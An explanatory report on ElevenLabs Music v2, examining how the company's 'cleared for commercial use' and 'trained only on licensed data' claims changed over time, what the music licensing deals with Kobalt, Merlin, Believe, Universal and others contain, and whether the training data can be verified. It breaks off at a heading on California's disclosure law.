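# Licensing and commercial-use rights behind ElevenLabs Music v2

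## What did ElevenLabs promise, and what does "cleared for commercial use" mean?

Music v2 is an AI model that generates complete songs, with or without vocals, from a written description. ElevenLabs, a company known mainly for synthetic speech, released it on 26 May 2026, according to Wieduwilt (2026), in *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*. The company had offered music generation since August 2025 as Eleven Music, which ran on an earlier model, v1. The new model can move from opera to heavy metal and back within one song, and can handle fast rap. Users can build a song section by section or regenerate a single passage, such as the bridge.

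Three products run on Music v2. ElevenLabs' June 2026 guide, *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, presents ElevenMusic as a consumer app for making, remixing and sharing songs, and ElevenCreative as the tool for marketing teams and other businesses. ElevenAPI, which received Music v2 some time after the launch, lets developers add music generation to their own software. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) explains that the company recommends ElevenCreative for an advertisement or a jingle.

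### The promise and its later wording

Using music in an advertisement normally means asking several rights holders for permission and paying them. ElevenLabs offered Music v2 as a way around that. Chowdhry's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching* quotes the key sentence of the launch post, by Imogen Mulliner of ElevenLabs. Mulliner described the model as "cleared for commercial use" and "trained only on licensed data". Mulliner also told customers that "every track you generate is yours to use" and promised "no sync fees, no clearance delays, no restrictions on how you deploy it". Wieduwilt's report repeats all of these points, and The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* also attributes the claim about training data to the company. The post no longer contains this wording, but the reports leave little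 doubt that it did at launch.

By 4 November 2026, ElevenLabs' post *Introducing Music v2* had replaced the earlier wording with a sentence describing the model as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers". The post still describes the model as "cleared for commercial use" and each track as the customer's to use, but it no longer includes the statement about training data or the phrase about restrictions. The paragraph on ElevenCreative, higher up, still includes "No sync fees. No clearance delays." The date of the edit and the reason for it are unknown.

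The original claim, "trained only on licensed data", covers the whole training set, so a single unlicensed recording would make it false. The revised claim, "built in partnership with" some labels and publishers, is much weaker because it would be true whatever else the training set contained. Both can be true of the same model, so the edit is not evidence that the original claim was wrong. But the post now describes ElevenLabs' business relationships and no longer makes the promise about training data that customers could read in May.

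ElevenLabs did not change all its other pages at the same time. They include the August 2025 announcement for developers, *Eleven Music, now available in the API*; a help page, *What is Eleven Music?*; a product page with the same title as the launch post, *Introducing Music v2*; a sales page for developers, *Eleven Music API*; and the technical documentation, *Eleven Music*. Except for the dates of the two announcements, each date below is a day on which the page had the wording shown.

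| Date | Page | Where the model came from | What customers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ElevenLabs, announcement for developers (early copy) | "trained on licensed data" | "cleared for broad commercial use" |
| 23 April 2026 | ElevenLabs, help page | made "in collaboration with" artists, labels and publishers | "cleared for broad commercial use" |
| 26 May 2026 | Launch post, as quoted by Chowdhry | "trained only on licensed data" | "cleared for commercial use", with "no restrictions" |
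| 8 June 2026 | ElevenLabs, product page | "Trained on licensed data only" | "Every track you generate is cleared for commercial use" |
| 4 November 2026 | ElevenLabs, launch post after the edit | "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers" | "cleared for commercial use" |
| 24 November 2026 | ElevenLabs, sales page for developers | "trained on licensed stems and music" | "broad commercial use" |
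| Early December 2026 | ElevenLabs, documentation | "Created in collaboration with labels, publishers, and artists" | "cleared for nearly all commercial uses" |

ElevenLabs has not dropped the training claim altogether. Its product page, *Introducing Music v2*, still had the claim as of 31 August, and the developers' page had a version of it in late November. Sangwon Hong, the company's manager for South Korea, also repeated it in June. The Asia Business Daily's *Eleven Labs Launches Next-Generation AI Music Generation Model 'Music v2'* quotes Hong on "thoroughly licensed data". But the claim has disappeared from a later copy of the August 2025 announcement, *Eleven Music, now available in the API*, as well as from the launch post. In that copy, the "first" music API trained on licensed data has become "one of the first", and the same phrase about artists, labels and publishers replaces the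 mention of licensed data. That copy has no certain date either.

ElevenLabs usually qualifies the word "commercial" with "broad" or "nearly all", but its launch post left the qualifier out. The post's phrase "no restrictions" did not match the company's own conditions even then. The FAQ on the June product page, two weeks after the launch, excludes film, television and larger commercial video games for anyone on a self-serve plan, meaning a subscription bought online on standard terms. The Decoder reported at launch that commercial clearance began with Starter, the cheapest paid plan.

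In the June guide, ElevenLabs applied the phrase "cleared for commercial use" only to ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI, although all three products use the same model with the same training. The clearance must therefore come at least partly from the contract attached to each product. The company has since written something close to this. When a newer version, v2.5, became the default in ElevenMusic on 11 September, *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) told users that they have rights to what they make on every plan, and added in smaller type that "Rights and commercial use vary by subscription tier". Music v2 remains available alongside v2.5.

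### What a business ordinarily has to clear

In the music trade, clearing a piece of music means getting every permission that a particular use requires. This is laborious because a recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody, harmony and lyrics) and usually belongs to songwriters and their publishers. The other covers the sound recording, or master, which is one performance of that composition, and usually belongs to an artist or a record label.

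For example, Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and recorded it in the 1970s, and Whitney Houston recorded it again in 1992. There is one composition and there are two masters, with different owners. Suppose a bakery wants to use Houston's version in a short film of its croissants. It needs both a synchronization (sync) licence from whoever controls Parton's composition, because the film will combine that composition with moving pictures, and a licence for the master from whoever controls Houston's recording. If the bakery hired a singer to record a new version, it would no longer need the licence for Houston's recording, but it would still need the sync licence.

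Either owner can refuse, or set a price that depends on where the advertisement will run, in which media and for how long. Many songs have several writers, each with their own publisher, and the bakery then needs consent for every share. This process creates the "sync fees" and "clearance delays" in ElevenLabs' promise. For a small business, those fees and delays usually rule out a famous song.

Small advertisers have long had a cheaper option in stock music, which a library has already cleared. NeoSounds, one such library, defines a "recording" in its licence to include the musical work and lyrics, and lets customers synchronize all of it with video, so one payment covers both copyrights. The library can offer this because it licenses only recordings it owns or controls.

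ElevenLabs offers the same convenience, but the bakery gets a newly generated track instead of choosing an existing song, so there is no known publisher or label to approach. The track still has both layers. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), the contract in force since 9 October, defines the output as sound recordings together with "the musical compositions embodied in them". A generated jingle's tune could resemble someone's composition, and its sound could resemble someone's recording. A stock library knows who wrote and performed each track it licenses, but nobody has that information for a newly generated track.

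### Four questions inside one word

"Cleared" can thus mean that the training was permitted, that the contract allows the use, that the output doesn't copy someone's work, or that someone owns the output. None of these establishes the others. For example, a developer can license every song it trains on and still have a model that produces a near-copy of one of them. A customer can generate an entirely original track and still not be allowed to use it on television because they bought the wrong plan.

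Suppose the bakery has six employees, gives up on Whitney Houston, and asks ElevenCreative for thirty seconds of cheerful accordion music as background for an online ad.

**Was the training permitted?** To train a music model, a developer copies many recordings, each of which contains a composition. The developer needs permission for both, unless a legal rule such as the US defence of fair use excuses the copying. Record labels sued ElevenLabs' competitors Suno and Udio over this issue. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, also sued Suno. A Munich court held that Suno had breached copyright by training on well-known songs without a licence, according to GEMA's statement *Court rules in favour of music creators*. ElevenLabs says it has licences. Its launch post mentions the music company Believe, and its first agreement with a major label, Universal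 Music Group, followed on 10 September (ElevenLabs, 2026).

The bakery took no part in the copying done for training and cannot inspect it. If some of the music turned out to be unlicensed, its owners would have their most direct claim against ElevenLabs, which made the copies. The bakery would more likely be affected indirectly, for example if ElevenLabs withdrew the model, as the Music Terms allow. For a small advertiser like the bakery, "trained only on licensed data" is mostly a reason to trust the supplier and does not grant permission to do anything.

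**Does the contract allow this use?** Under the Music Terms, a customer may use output in "any digital or non-digital media", within the limits of its plan, and may synchronize it with audiovisual content. This covers an online advertisement and, as far as ElevenLabs is concerned, serves as both the sync licence and the master licence. With six employees, the bakery needs at least the Scale plan, because the cheaper plans are for individuals only. Even Scale would not cover running the advertisement on local radio or television.

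A contract binds only the parties to it. ElevenLabs can promise not to object to the bakery's advertisement and can waive any fee it is owed, but it cannot give permission on behalf of a songwriter who has never dealt with the company.

**Does the output copy someone's work?** That songwriter matters if the accordion tune turns out to be theirs. A training licence may not help, since permission to copy a song to train a model does not by itself include permission to publish a new recording of its melody in an advertisement. The launch promise cannot settle the question either. It covered "every track you generate", so ElevenLabs declared the bakery's jingle cleared before the jingle existed. The company could base that declaration on how it built the model and what the contract permits, but not on a comparison between the jingle and other people's songs.

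The Music Terms assign that comparison to the customer, who is "responsible for reviewing Output for clearance before using, publishing, or distributing it". The customer also warrants that its use of the output will not violate anyone else's rights. ElevenLabs therefore markets the music as already cleared, while its contract leaves clearance to the bakery. The two are partly compatible, because the marketing refers to the fees and negotiations that come with a known song, and the contract to the chance that a new track resembles an old one. But an advertiser would be wrong to take "cleared" to mean that somebody has checked the track.

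Some of ElevenLabs' rules lower the odds of a match with an existing song. Customers may not put the name of an artist or songwriter, the title of a song or a distinctive part of its lyrics into a prompt, and the company screens any recording that a customer uploads as a guide to style. These measures apply only to the model's inputs. To check the output, the baker can play the jingle to a few people who know a lot of music, search for any lyrics, and run the file through a song-recognition service. These checks are sensible but can't rule out a match, because no complete register of melodies exists.

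**Does anyone own the output?** ElevenLabs wrote in May that each track is "yours to use", which is a statement about permission. The Music Terms go further and leave the customer with all rights in the output, but only "as between you and ElevenLabs". The company thereby gives up any claim of its own, but it cannot create a copyright if the law recognises none in machine-generated music. Whether the law does depends on the country and on how much of the work a person contributed. A bakery on the right plan could therefore lawfully advertise with an original generated jingle and still have no copyright with which to stop a rival from using it.

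## Which music companies licensed their catalogues to ElevenLabs, and on what terms?

At least seven music companies have licensed music to ElevenLabs: LANDR, SourceAudio, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe, Ditto Music and Universal Music Group. Universal signed after the release of v2, and for a different product. The contracts are confidential, and most public information about the financial terms comes from messages Kobalt sent to its songwriters in August 2025, which journalists obtained. There may be more licensors, because ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, mentioned "a number of other partners" that month without naming them, according to Billboard.

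### LANDR and SourceAudio, before August 2025

Billboard reported that ElevenLabs already had deals with LANDR and SourceAudio when it launched Eleven Music on 5 August 2025. Both companies gather music from many small owners and license it in bulk to AI developers.

LANDR sells music-production tools and distributes independent artists' recordings to streaming services. Its opt-in licensing programme, Fair Trade AI, had more than 30,000 artists and hundreds of thousands of tracks in July 2026, according to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026). LANDR originally promised these artists 20% of the proceeds from tools trained on their music. Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* (2026) reports that the share has since risen to 25% of net licensing revenue, divided according to each artist's contribution to the dataset. LANDR also set aside $1 million for advances,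 which it will recover from the artists' later earnings. It planned the first payouts for July 2026, eleven months after Billboard reported the ElevenLabs deal.

Those are the terms between LANDR and its artists. Neither the price ElevenLabs pays LANDR nor the number of tracks it licensed is public. LANDR describes what it licenses as music, without separating the copyright in the composition from the copyright in the master recording. An artist who wrote and recorded a song alone can license both, but an artist who recorded somebody else's song can license only the master.

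SourceAudio is much larger, with 33 million songs from more than 4,000 catalogues on its platform, where producers of films, television and advertising find music to license. On 22 July 2025, SourceAudio (2025) announced that it had become ElevenLabs' preferred licensing partner and would offer it "millions of pre-cleared songs" for training. By then, the owners of 14 million songs had opted in to SourceAudio's AI programme. SourceAudio describes all of these songs as cleared for both the recording and the composition.

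Many of SourceAudio's catalogues are production-music libraries, which commission music to play behind films and advertisements. Such a library often owns the copyrights in both the composition and the recording of everything it offers, so it can license them with a single signature. This makes production music much easier to license for training than pop songs.

The 14 million figure covers what SourceAudio has available, and ElevenLabs may have licensed far less. Drew Silverstein, SourceAudio's president of AI strategy, explained in Music AI's *Building a Fair Future for AI and Music* that owners are opted out by default and decide on each deal separately, after seeing its main terms. An owner in the programme could therefore still refuse ElevenLabs. Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* also found it unclear whether every SourceAudio track was usable.

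SourceAudio pays owners either up front or over the term of each agreement, according to its *A New Chapter in Music Licensing* (2025). Some catalogues were earning more than $100,000 a year from deals SourceAudio made in May 2025, before the ElevenLabs announcement, which gave no price. SourceAudio bars AI companies from replicating songs directly.

### Merlin and Kobalt, 5 August 2025

The next two licensors, Merlin and Kobalt, came with the launch of Eleven Music. Merlin negotiates with digital services for independent record labels and distributors, about 30,000 of them by Billboard's count, and can license masters. In ElevenLabs' launch press release (2025), Merlin said its members hold 15% of the recorded-music market. Kobalt is a music publisher, so it can license compositions. It said in the same release that it serves more than a million songs and represents, on average, over 35%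 of the top 100 songs and albums in the United States and Britain.

The Kobalt and Merlin deals are both opt-in. Kobalt asked its songwriters whether to take part. In the Merlin deal, Merlin's member companies decide, and whether a label must ask each of its artists depends on their contract.

None of this music was in the basic model that went on sale that day. That model used production music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. ElevenLabs tied both deals to a later model, "Eleven Music Pro", which it planned to release in the following months. It is unclear which Merlin and Kobalt works, if any, went into v2.

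Very few songs could have qualified at first. Laurent Hubert, Kobalt's chief executive, set out two conditions in a note to clients, which Music Business Worldwide obtained. Kobalt had to control all of the composition's mechanical rights (the right to reproduce the song), and Merlin had to clear the matching master recording. If either permission is missing or covers only part of the song, ElevenLabs still needs someone else's consent.

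If three people wrote a song and Kobalt represents only two of them, the song fails the first condition, even if those two want to take part. If Kobalt represents all three but a singer signed to Sony recorded the song, it fails the second condition, because Merlin cannot license Sony's recording.

These conditions would have excluded most of the hits that make up Kobalt's 35%, because current hits tend to have several writers with different publishers, and the major labels own many of the recordings. The songs most likely to qualify were written entirely by Kobalt songwriters and released on independent labels.

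Hubert called the arrangement a "pilot" and expected it to expand. A composition that Kobalt fully controls can also qualify if the recording belongs to another company that has licensed music to ElevenLabs. Each new deal for recordings could therefore bring in more of Kobalt's songs, provided their writers opt in.

### How ElevenLabs pays Kobalt's songwriters

Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years, according to an email Kobalt sent its songwriters, which Billboard reported on. Participants receive a share of a royalty pool, based on how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training relative to everyone else's. "Digital proxies" then adjust that share. According to a source close to the deal, these measure the songs' popularity on other digital platforms, though the source would not say which measures are used.

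Publishing and recordings each receive about half of the royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide. On streaming services, publishing typically gets about a quarter. US publishers often blame that smaller share on section 115 of the Copyright Act, which requires them to license songs for reproduction at rates they cannot negotiate freely. No such rule covers AI training, so a publisher can refuse to license its songs until it is offered a price it accepts. In sync licensing, where publishers can also refuse, the two sides already receive more equal payments.

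The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that ElevenLabs pays $1,000,000 into the pool in one year, and half of it, $500,000, goes to publishing. ElevenLabs has trained on 10,000 compositions. Each has a popularity weight, and the average weight is 1. Two songwriters each have 20 compositions in the training set. If only the number of works counted, each songwriter would get 20/10,000 of the money, or $1,000. With the weights, the result is different:

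| Songwriter (invented) | Works used | Weight per work | Share of total weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of popular songs | 20 | 3 | 60/10,000 = 0.6% | $3,000 |
| Writer of little-known songs | 20 | 0.5 | 10/10,000 = 0.1% | $500 |

With the usual streaming split, the publishing side would have had only $250,000, and both payments would be half as large. They would also halve if ElevenLabs added another 10,000 works of average popularity without putting more money into the pool. A songwriter's payment therefore depends on the size of the pool and how fast the training set grows, neither of which is public. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing* quotes a Kobalt representative describing the deal as revenue sharing, which suggests that the pool grows with ElevenLabs' sales.

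The formula bases payment on the works in the training set, regardless of what the model generates. If customers generate thousands of tracks that draw heavily on one songwriter's work, that songwriter earns no more than another with the same number of equally popular works in the training set. Paying by influence would require a reliable way to trace an output back to particular training songs.

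Kobalt also obtained a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, which requires ElevenLabs to improve Kobalt's terms to match any better deal a record company negotiates. As a hypothetical example, if Kobalt received $10 per work and a label then negotiated $12, ElevenLabs would have to pay Kobalt $12 too, so the concession would cost ElevenLabs more than the label gained.

This clause protects publishers' equal share against later deals. Billboard noted that David Israelite, head of the US National Music Publishers' Association, had argued in April 2025 that a song is worth at least as much to an AI model as its recording. But Music Business Worldwide pointed out that large record companies that want a bigger share than publishers may find ElevenLabs a less attractive partner.

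Much less is known about Merlin's deal. A source told Billboard that its payment structure and safeguards were similar to Kobalt's, but the length of the licence is not public.

### Safeguards promised to rights holders

Kobalt's messages to its clients, as reported by Billboard and Music Business Worldwide, listed several protections against misuse of their work:

- **No names or lyrics in the output.** The ban covers song titles and the names of artists, songwriters, publishers and labels. Because Eleven Music generates songs with words, "lyrics" presumably means the lyrics of existing songs.
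- **No identifiable soundalikes.** A soundalike is a new recording that imitates a particular performer or song.
- **Watermarking and fingerprinting.** A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio that identifies where it came from. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that software can compare with a database. ElevenLabs uses both to monitor where its output goes.
- **An outside filter.** A third party, acceptable to both companies, detects and blocks copyrighted material in the output.

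The promise about soundalikes gives labels more protection than US copyright law does. Copyright in a recording covers copying of the recorded sounds, but not a new performance that imitates them.

ElevenLabs backed these promises with its ban on naming artists or songs in prompts. At launch, the ban also covered album titles and the names of labels and publishers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. Customers also could not prompt the model to mimic a recording artist in a misleading way.

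Rules about prompts cannot prevent all copying, since a model may reproduce part of a training song even when nobody asks for it. The outside filter is meant to catch such cases. In the published parts of his note, Hubert did not name the company that would run it, and it is unclear whether the filter works on v2. Even if it does, a filter that finds copied recordings can miss a familiar melody in a new arrangement, so an advertiser cannot treat passing the filter as clearance.

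### Believe, 30 April 2026, and Ditto Music

Believe is a French company that distributes and markets recordings for independent artists and labels. It also owns TuneCore, a service for artists who release their own music. Believe confirmed its licence with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026, less than four weeks before the release of v2, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. Neither the price nor the number of recordings licensed is public.

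Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's founder and chief executive, explained the company's reasoning in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. He thinks AI will help people make better music, and he favours services that let artists download what they create. But he thinks these services must license the music they train on and pay fairly for it, and Believe refuses to distribute tracks from services that don't.

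TuneCore has disclosed more about what its artists agree to. TuneCore (2026) describes the ElevenLabs arrangement as a licence to train models on recordings, with compensation for participating catalogues. It says there is "No attributable consumer-facing activation today", which seems to mean that ElevenLabs does not yet offer the public any feature tied to a particular TuneCore artist. TuneCore mentions only recordings and does not explain who licenses the compositions, although many of its artists write their own songs.

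TuneCore calls its programme opt-in, but an artist who joins may have eligible music used for AI training without being asked about each developer. TuneCore says it gives artists a 20-day review period only when an AI product might generate something associated with them, such as a remix. Artists can opt out of Udio and stay in the programme, but the settings listed by TuneCore (2026) include no such option for ElevenLabs. To withdraw from ElevenLabs, an artist apparently has to leave the whole programme, which also includes TuneCore's help against unauthorised AI use.

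Ditto Music, another distributor for independent artists, also lists ElevenLabs among its licensed partners. Under the terms in Ditto's *AI Music Licensing*, artists can opt in single releases, which gives them a finer choice than TuneCore does. They must own all rights in their recordings and have permission from any collaborators. Ditto pays them a varying share of the revenue from each deal, and the licence is non-exclusive and limited to training. The page is undated, so Ditto's deal may have come before or after v2.

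Other licensors are also still free to work with ElevenLabs' competitors. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe have all licensed Udio. Believe (2026) announced a partnership with Suno on 8 September, covering music from participating artists and labels.

### Universal Music Group, 10 September 2026

Universal, the world's largest music company, owns record labels and a music publisher, so it can license both master recordings and compositions, though many of its songs have co-writers with other publishers. Its agreement with ElevenLabs lasts several years.

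Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs came three and a half months after v2 was released and does not concern v2. The two companies plan a new platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new versions of songs by participating artists, as well as "personalized vocal experiences". The announcement describes the platform as separate from ElevenLabs' existing music products, including the Music API and ElevenMusic. A business that uses v2 to make background music for an advertisement therefore gets no rights to Universal's catalogue from this deal.

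ElevenLabs had no licence from a major label when it released v2 in May. If it had trained the model "only on licensed data", as it claimed at the time, then the training set contained no recordings that needed a licence from Universal, Sony or Warner. The Universal deal came later, so its announcement is not proof that v2 learned from famous pop records.

Universal has not offered its whole catalogue to the new platform either. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* noted that the announcement named no artists and gave no launch date or financial terms. The announcement also did not specify who will own the remixes or whether fans may upload them to streaming services. The platform was still in development in September.

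The Next Web was particularly uneasy about the vocal features because ElevenLabs is best known for cloning voices and record companies have fought hard against unauthorised imitations of their artists. It suggested Universal would likely answer that, if synthetic vocals are going to exist anyway, a label would rather have the artist's consent and a payment. ElevenLabs' record on consent is mixed. It licenses some famous voices from their owners, but two voice actors sued it for allegedly cloning their voices, and the company settled in November 2025. A class action by journalists and voice workers was still under way in September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*.

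If the deal gave Universal better terms for its recordings than Kobalt had for its songs, the MFN clause could require ElevenLabs to pay Kobalt more. But the clause may not cover a separate platform that uses other music. Neither Universal's terms nor the full wording of the clause is public.

### What happens to the model when a licence ends?

If Kobalt's two-year licence began with the announcement, it will expire in August 2027. A streaming service that loses the rights to a song takes it down, but removing a song from a trained model is harder. During training, every song slightly changes the same very large set of numerical settings, so ElevenLabs has no separate piece of the model it could delete to remove Kobalt's songs. The dependable way to remove them is to train a new model without them, which takes time and money.

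After the two years, the contract might require ElevenLabs to withdraw any model trained on Kobalt's works, or let it keep using existing models as long as it kept paying royalties. It might also let ElevenLabs use those models indefinitely without further payment, in which case songwriters would receive two years of royalties for a permanent contribution to the model. No public source shows which of these terms Kobalt agreed to, or what Merlin and Believe agreed to.

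Ditto Music comes closest to explaining what happens to trained models after music is withdrawn. It warns artists that models trained before they opt out "may continue to operate", because Ditto cannot undo the training. If its deal with a developer ends, Ditto stops supplying music to that developer but does not promise that the developer will withdraw its models. TuneCore similarly promises to tell its AI partners to stop "future participation" when an artist leaves, "where applicable".

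These statements show what two distributors tell their own artists, and Kobalt had more bargaining power than a single artist. Still, they suggest that opting out usually prevents only future training. An artist who is unsure about ElevenLabs is therefore better off deciding before handing over the music, since opting out later may have little effect on models that already exist.

### What artists and the music business made of the deals

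Much of the published praise comes from people with a stake in the deals. Jeremy Sirota, then Merlin's chief executive, said Merlin's agreement showed that independent companies could negotiate thoughtful terms with AI developers. Hubert told Kobalt's clients that Kobalt's deal gave them "true choice" about generative AI. Kobalt's representative, quoted by ETCentric, listed its benefits as a new source of income, a share in future growth and strong protection against misuse.

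Some musicians have also praised ElevenMusic. Amy Stroup of the duo Danger Twins told Music Business Worldwide that the app closely resembles the way songwriters work and gives them new ways to involve fans. Kevin Jonas Sr., who manages the duo, liked that artists keep their ownership and rights. Roahn Hylton, a producer, called an album made for the app a healthy collaboration between AI and artists, and stressed that real singers had performed the vocals. All three were involved with that album or its artists. They were also praising an app that presents musicians by name, which is different from having their songs used anonymously as training data.

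The main objection is that a label or distributor can opt in to a deal without the artist having made a choice. AI Musicpreneur (2026), summarising a Billboard investigation from April, reported that Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement allows the company to license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". Some artists elsewhere have negotiated a right to approve AI uses, but AI Musicpreneur noted that this right often does not cover licences for a whole catalogue. The investigation covered contracts across the industry and does not show that ElevenLabs received any particular artist's music against their wishes.

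The distributor Unchained Music promises not to license music for AI training without each rights holder's explicit, informed consent, and it objects to companies that rely on broad terms of service instead. SourceAudio could reply that its rights holders give such consent for each deal, and Kobalt could say much the same about its songwriters. The objection applies more strongly to TuneCore's arrangement, where joining one programme can cover training by several developers.

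A self-releasing artist whose distributor is not a Merlin member may have nobody to negotiate for them (Interspace Music, 2026). LANDR, TuneCore and Ditto run programmes that partly fill this gap, but only for their own customers.

ElevenLabs advertises that v2 has no sync fees, which are income for songwriters and production-music libraries. Some of them have therefore licensed their work to a product that could take their customers. Royalties from training may not make up for any lost income, particularly for libraries, whose main business is the kind of background music that v2 makes cheaply.

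Kobalt anticipated this worry in its August 2025 email. Kobalt described Eleven Music as a source of custom background music for brands and studios, novelty songs, and material for social media, and said it was meant to add value alongside traditional uses of songs without replacing them. Despite this stated intent, brands may still choose the cheaper option.

In April 2026, ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic as a place where fans can stream and remix songs, with music from about 4,000 artists. Billboard saw this as a significant shift away from the professional customers that Kobalt had described to its songwriters. Billboard could not establish whether the new business would change how ElevenLabs pays those songwriters.

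## Can anyone check that the model was trained only on licensed music?

Nobody outside ElevenLabs can check this from public information. The company does not appear to have published the number of tracks used to train v1 or v2, a list of the works or catalogues, or the dates it collected them. The only public evidence is scattered remarks from ElevenLabs, its licensors and journalists' sources, which make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

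### What the public knows about the training data

The clearest information is about v1, which was trained on production music, according to Music Business Worldwide. ElevenLabs' own press release was vaguer, and the company credited the model to "a range of partners". Data Phoenix's *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs* quotes Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, as saying the company was "strictly using data we have access to". Taken literally, that would include any song ElevenLabs could download. Staniszewski was probably speaking loosely, because on launch day he also told Bloomberg that a key aim was to make sure the company's work was licensed, according to Billboard.

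Believe is the only named supplier of licensed music for v2, and its role is uncertain. The Decoder reported that the licensed data came "partly" through Believe. AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenLabs Music v2* interpreted the launch post's mention of Believe as a sign of closer ties with the music industry in general, which would not mean that the model was trained on Believe's recordings. The licence became public shortly before v2, so ElevenLabs would have had very little time to train on new recordings unless it received them well before the announcement.

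ElevenLabs has disclosed even less about v2.5. Mulliner's announcement of the model does not mention training data, except to point out that the Universal agreement is separate.

ElevenCreative also offers fine-tuned versions of the music model, each trained further on its own small set of additional recordings. Customers can make these versions from their own tracks, but ElevenLabs has also made some itself, including "70s Cambodian Rock" and "Mozart-Style Symphony". The company's documentation does not identify the recordings it used. Even recordings of Mozart symphonies could need licences, because modern recordings are usually still under copyright although the compositions are not.

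### Did "Eleven Music Pro" become v2?

In August 2025, a source told Billboard to expect Eleven Music Pro, the model tied to the Merlin and Kobalt deals, in "the coming weeks or months". Sixteen months later, the documentation lists v1, v2 and v2.5, but no Pro model, and ElevenLabs seems never to have explained what happened to it. (ElevenLabs also sells a subscription plan called Pro, which has nothing to do with this. Billboard listed the plan in August 2025, when the Pro model did not yet exist.)

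ElevenLabs may have released Pro under a new name, v2. This was the next major model after v1 and came less than ten months after the announcement. ElevenLabs also had a good reason to use Kobalt's songs soon, since the licence lasts only two years. But Music Business Worldwide described Pro as an offering alongside a "basic tier", which sounds more like a premium product than a replacement for v1. ElevenLabs may instead have trained v2 on some of the Merlin and Kobalt music and dropped the Pro name, or it may have postponed or abandoned Pro.

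ElevenLabs' current description of v2 credits publishers as well as artists and labels, but those publishers don't necessarily include Kobalt. The company was already using almost the same wording before it released v2, and production-music libraries often act as publishers too.

A customer who trusts v2 because of the Merlin and Kobalt deals may therefore be relying on deals that had no part in its training. This does not make the training claim less likely to be true, because a model trained entirely on licensed production music would also satisfy it.

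Kobalt's songwriters may be able to tell from their royalties whether ElevenLabs trained v2 on their songs, because the royalties depend on how many of their works it used for training. A payment linked to v2 would show that it had used at least some of them, but no royalty statement showing such a payment has become public.

### Music that customers upload

ElevenLabs can also get training data from its customers. Its Terms of Service for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, updated on 9 October, give it a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to what customers upload and generate (ElevenLabs, 2026). It may use this material to improve its services and develop new ones. Customers can opt out of training, but this does not affect anything ElevenLabs has already done with their material.

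Although those Terms are newer than v2, the practice predates it. ElevenLabs says on a help page that it uses certain customer data to improve its "audio models for everyone" unless the customer switches this off. A screenshot of the switch dates from 31 December 2025, five months before v2 came out. By default, the company does not train on data from Enterprise customers.

ElevenLabs has not made public whether any of this material went into v2. The general Terms seem written mainly for speech, since they define output as audio from voice models or text from language models. But music customers can also upload recordings, either about 30 seconds of audio to guide the style of a new track or whole tracks for fine-tuning.

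If ElevenLabs did train v2 on such uploads, it could still call them licensed data, because every customer grants it a licence. But customers may not own what they upload. Suppose the baker from the earlier example uploads part of an unreleased demo by a friend's band as a guide for the jingle. Under the Terms, the baker promises to hold all the necessary rights. Because that promise is false, ElevenLabs might have a claim against the baker, but it would not have the band's permission.

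ElevenLabs screens both kinds of upload for copyright, which should catch many well-known songs. It has not explained how the screening works. If the software compares uploads with a database of released recordings, it will miss the demo.

Some Enterprise customers may fine-tune the model on catalogues they own, without any screening. That music should stay out of the model everyone else uses as long as the default setting for Enterprise data applies.

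### Certificates and audits

A developer can ask an outside organisation to certify its training data. The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies generative models whose developers avoided unlicensed copyrighted material. Willison reports in *Fairly Trained launches certification for generative AI models that respect creators’ rights* that its leader, Ed Newton-Rex, left Stability AI over ethical concerns about how developers were training models. Most of the thirteen companies and models that Fairly Trained listed on 13 December 2025 are in music, including the song generators Boomy and Soundful.

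ElevenLabs was not on that list. It may have obtained a certificate since then, but its documentation from early December 2026 does not mention one. Certification is voluntary, so a company may be missing from the list because it never applied rather than because it failed.

The licensors could also check. Music contracts often let a licensor inspect the other side's accounts, but no public source shows whether Kobalt, Merlin or the others have this right with ElevenLabs or have used it. A royalty audit would probably not settle the question. If ElevenLabs reported that it trained on 10,000 compositions, 400 of them from Kobalt, Kobalt's auditor would want to confirm that the 400 was not too low and the 10,000 not too high, since both numbers affect what Kobalt earns. Any unlicensed songs that ElevenLabs had trained on but left out of the report would not affect Kobalt's share. The auditor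 would have little reason to look for them and could find them only by examining the training files.

A licence can require a stronger check. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, offers an AI training licence that requires developers to build attribution software from the company Sureel into the training process. The software helps estimate what percentage of an output is due to each training example, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. It has to be in place during training, so ElevenLabs could not simply add it to v2 now. There is no sign that ElevenLabs used such software when it trained v2.

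### California's disclosure law

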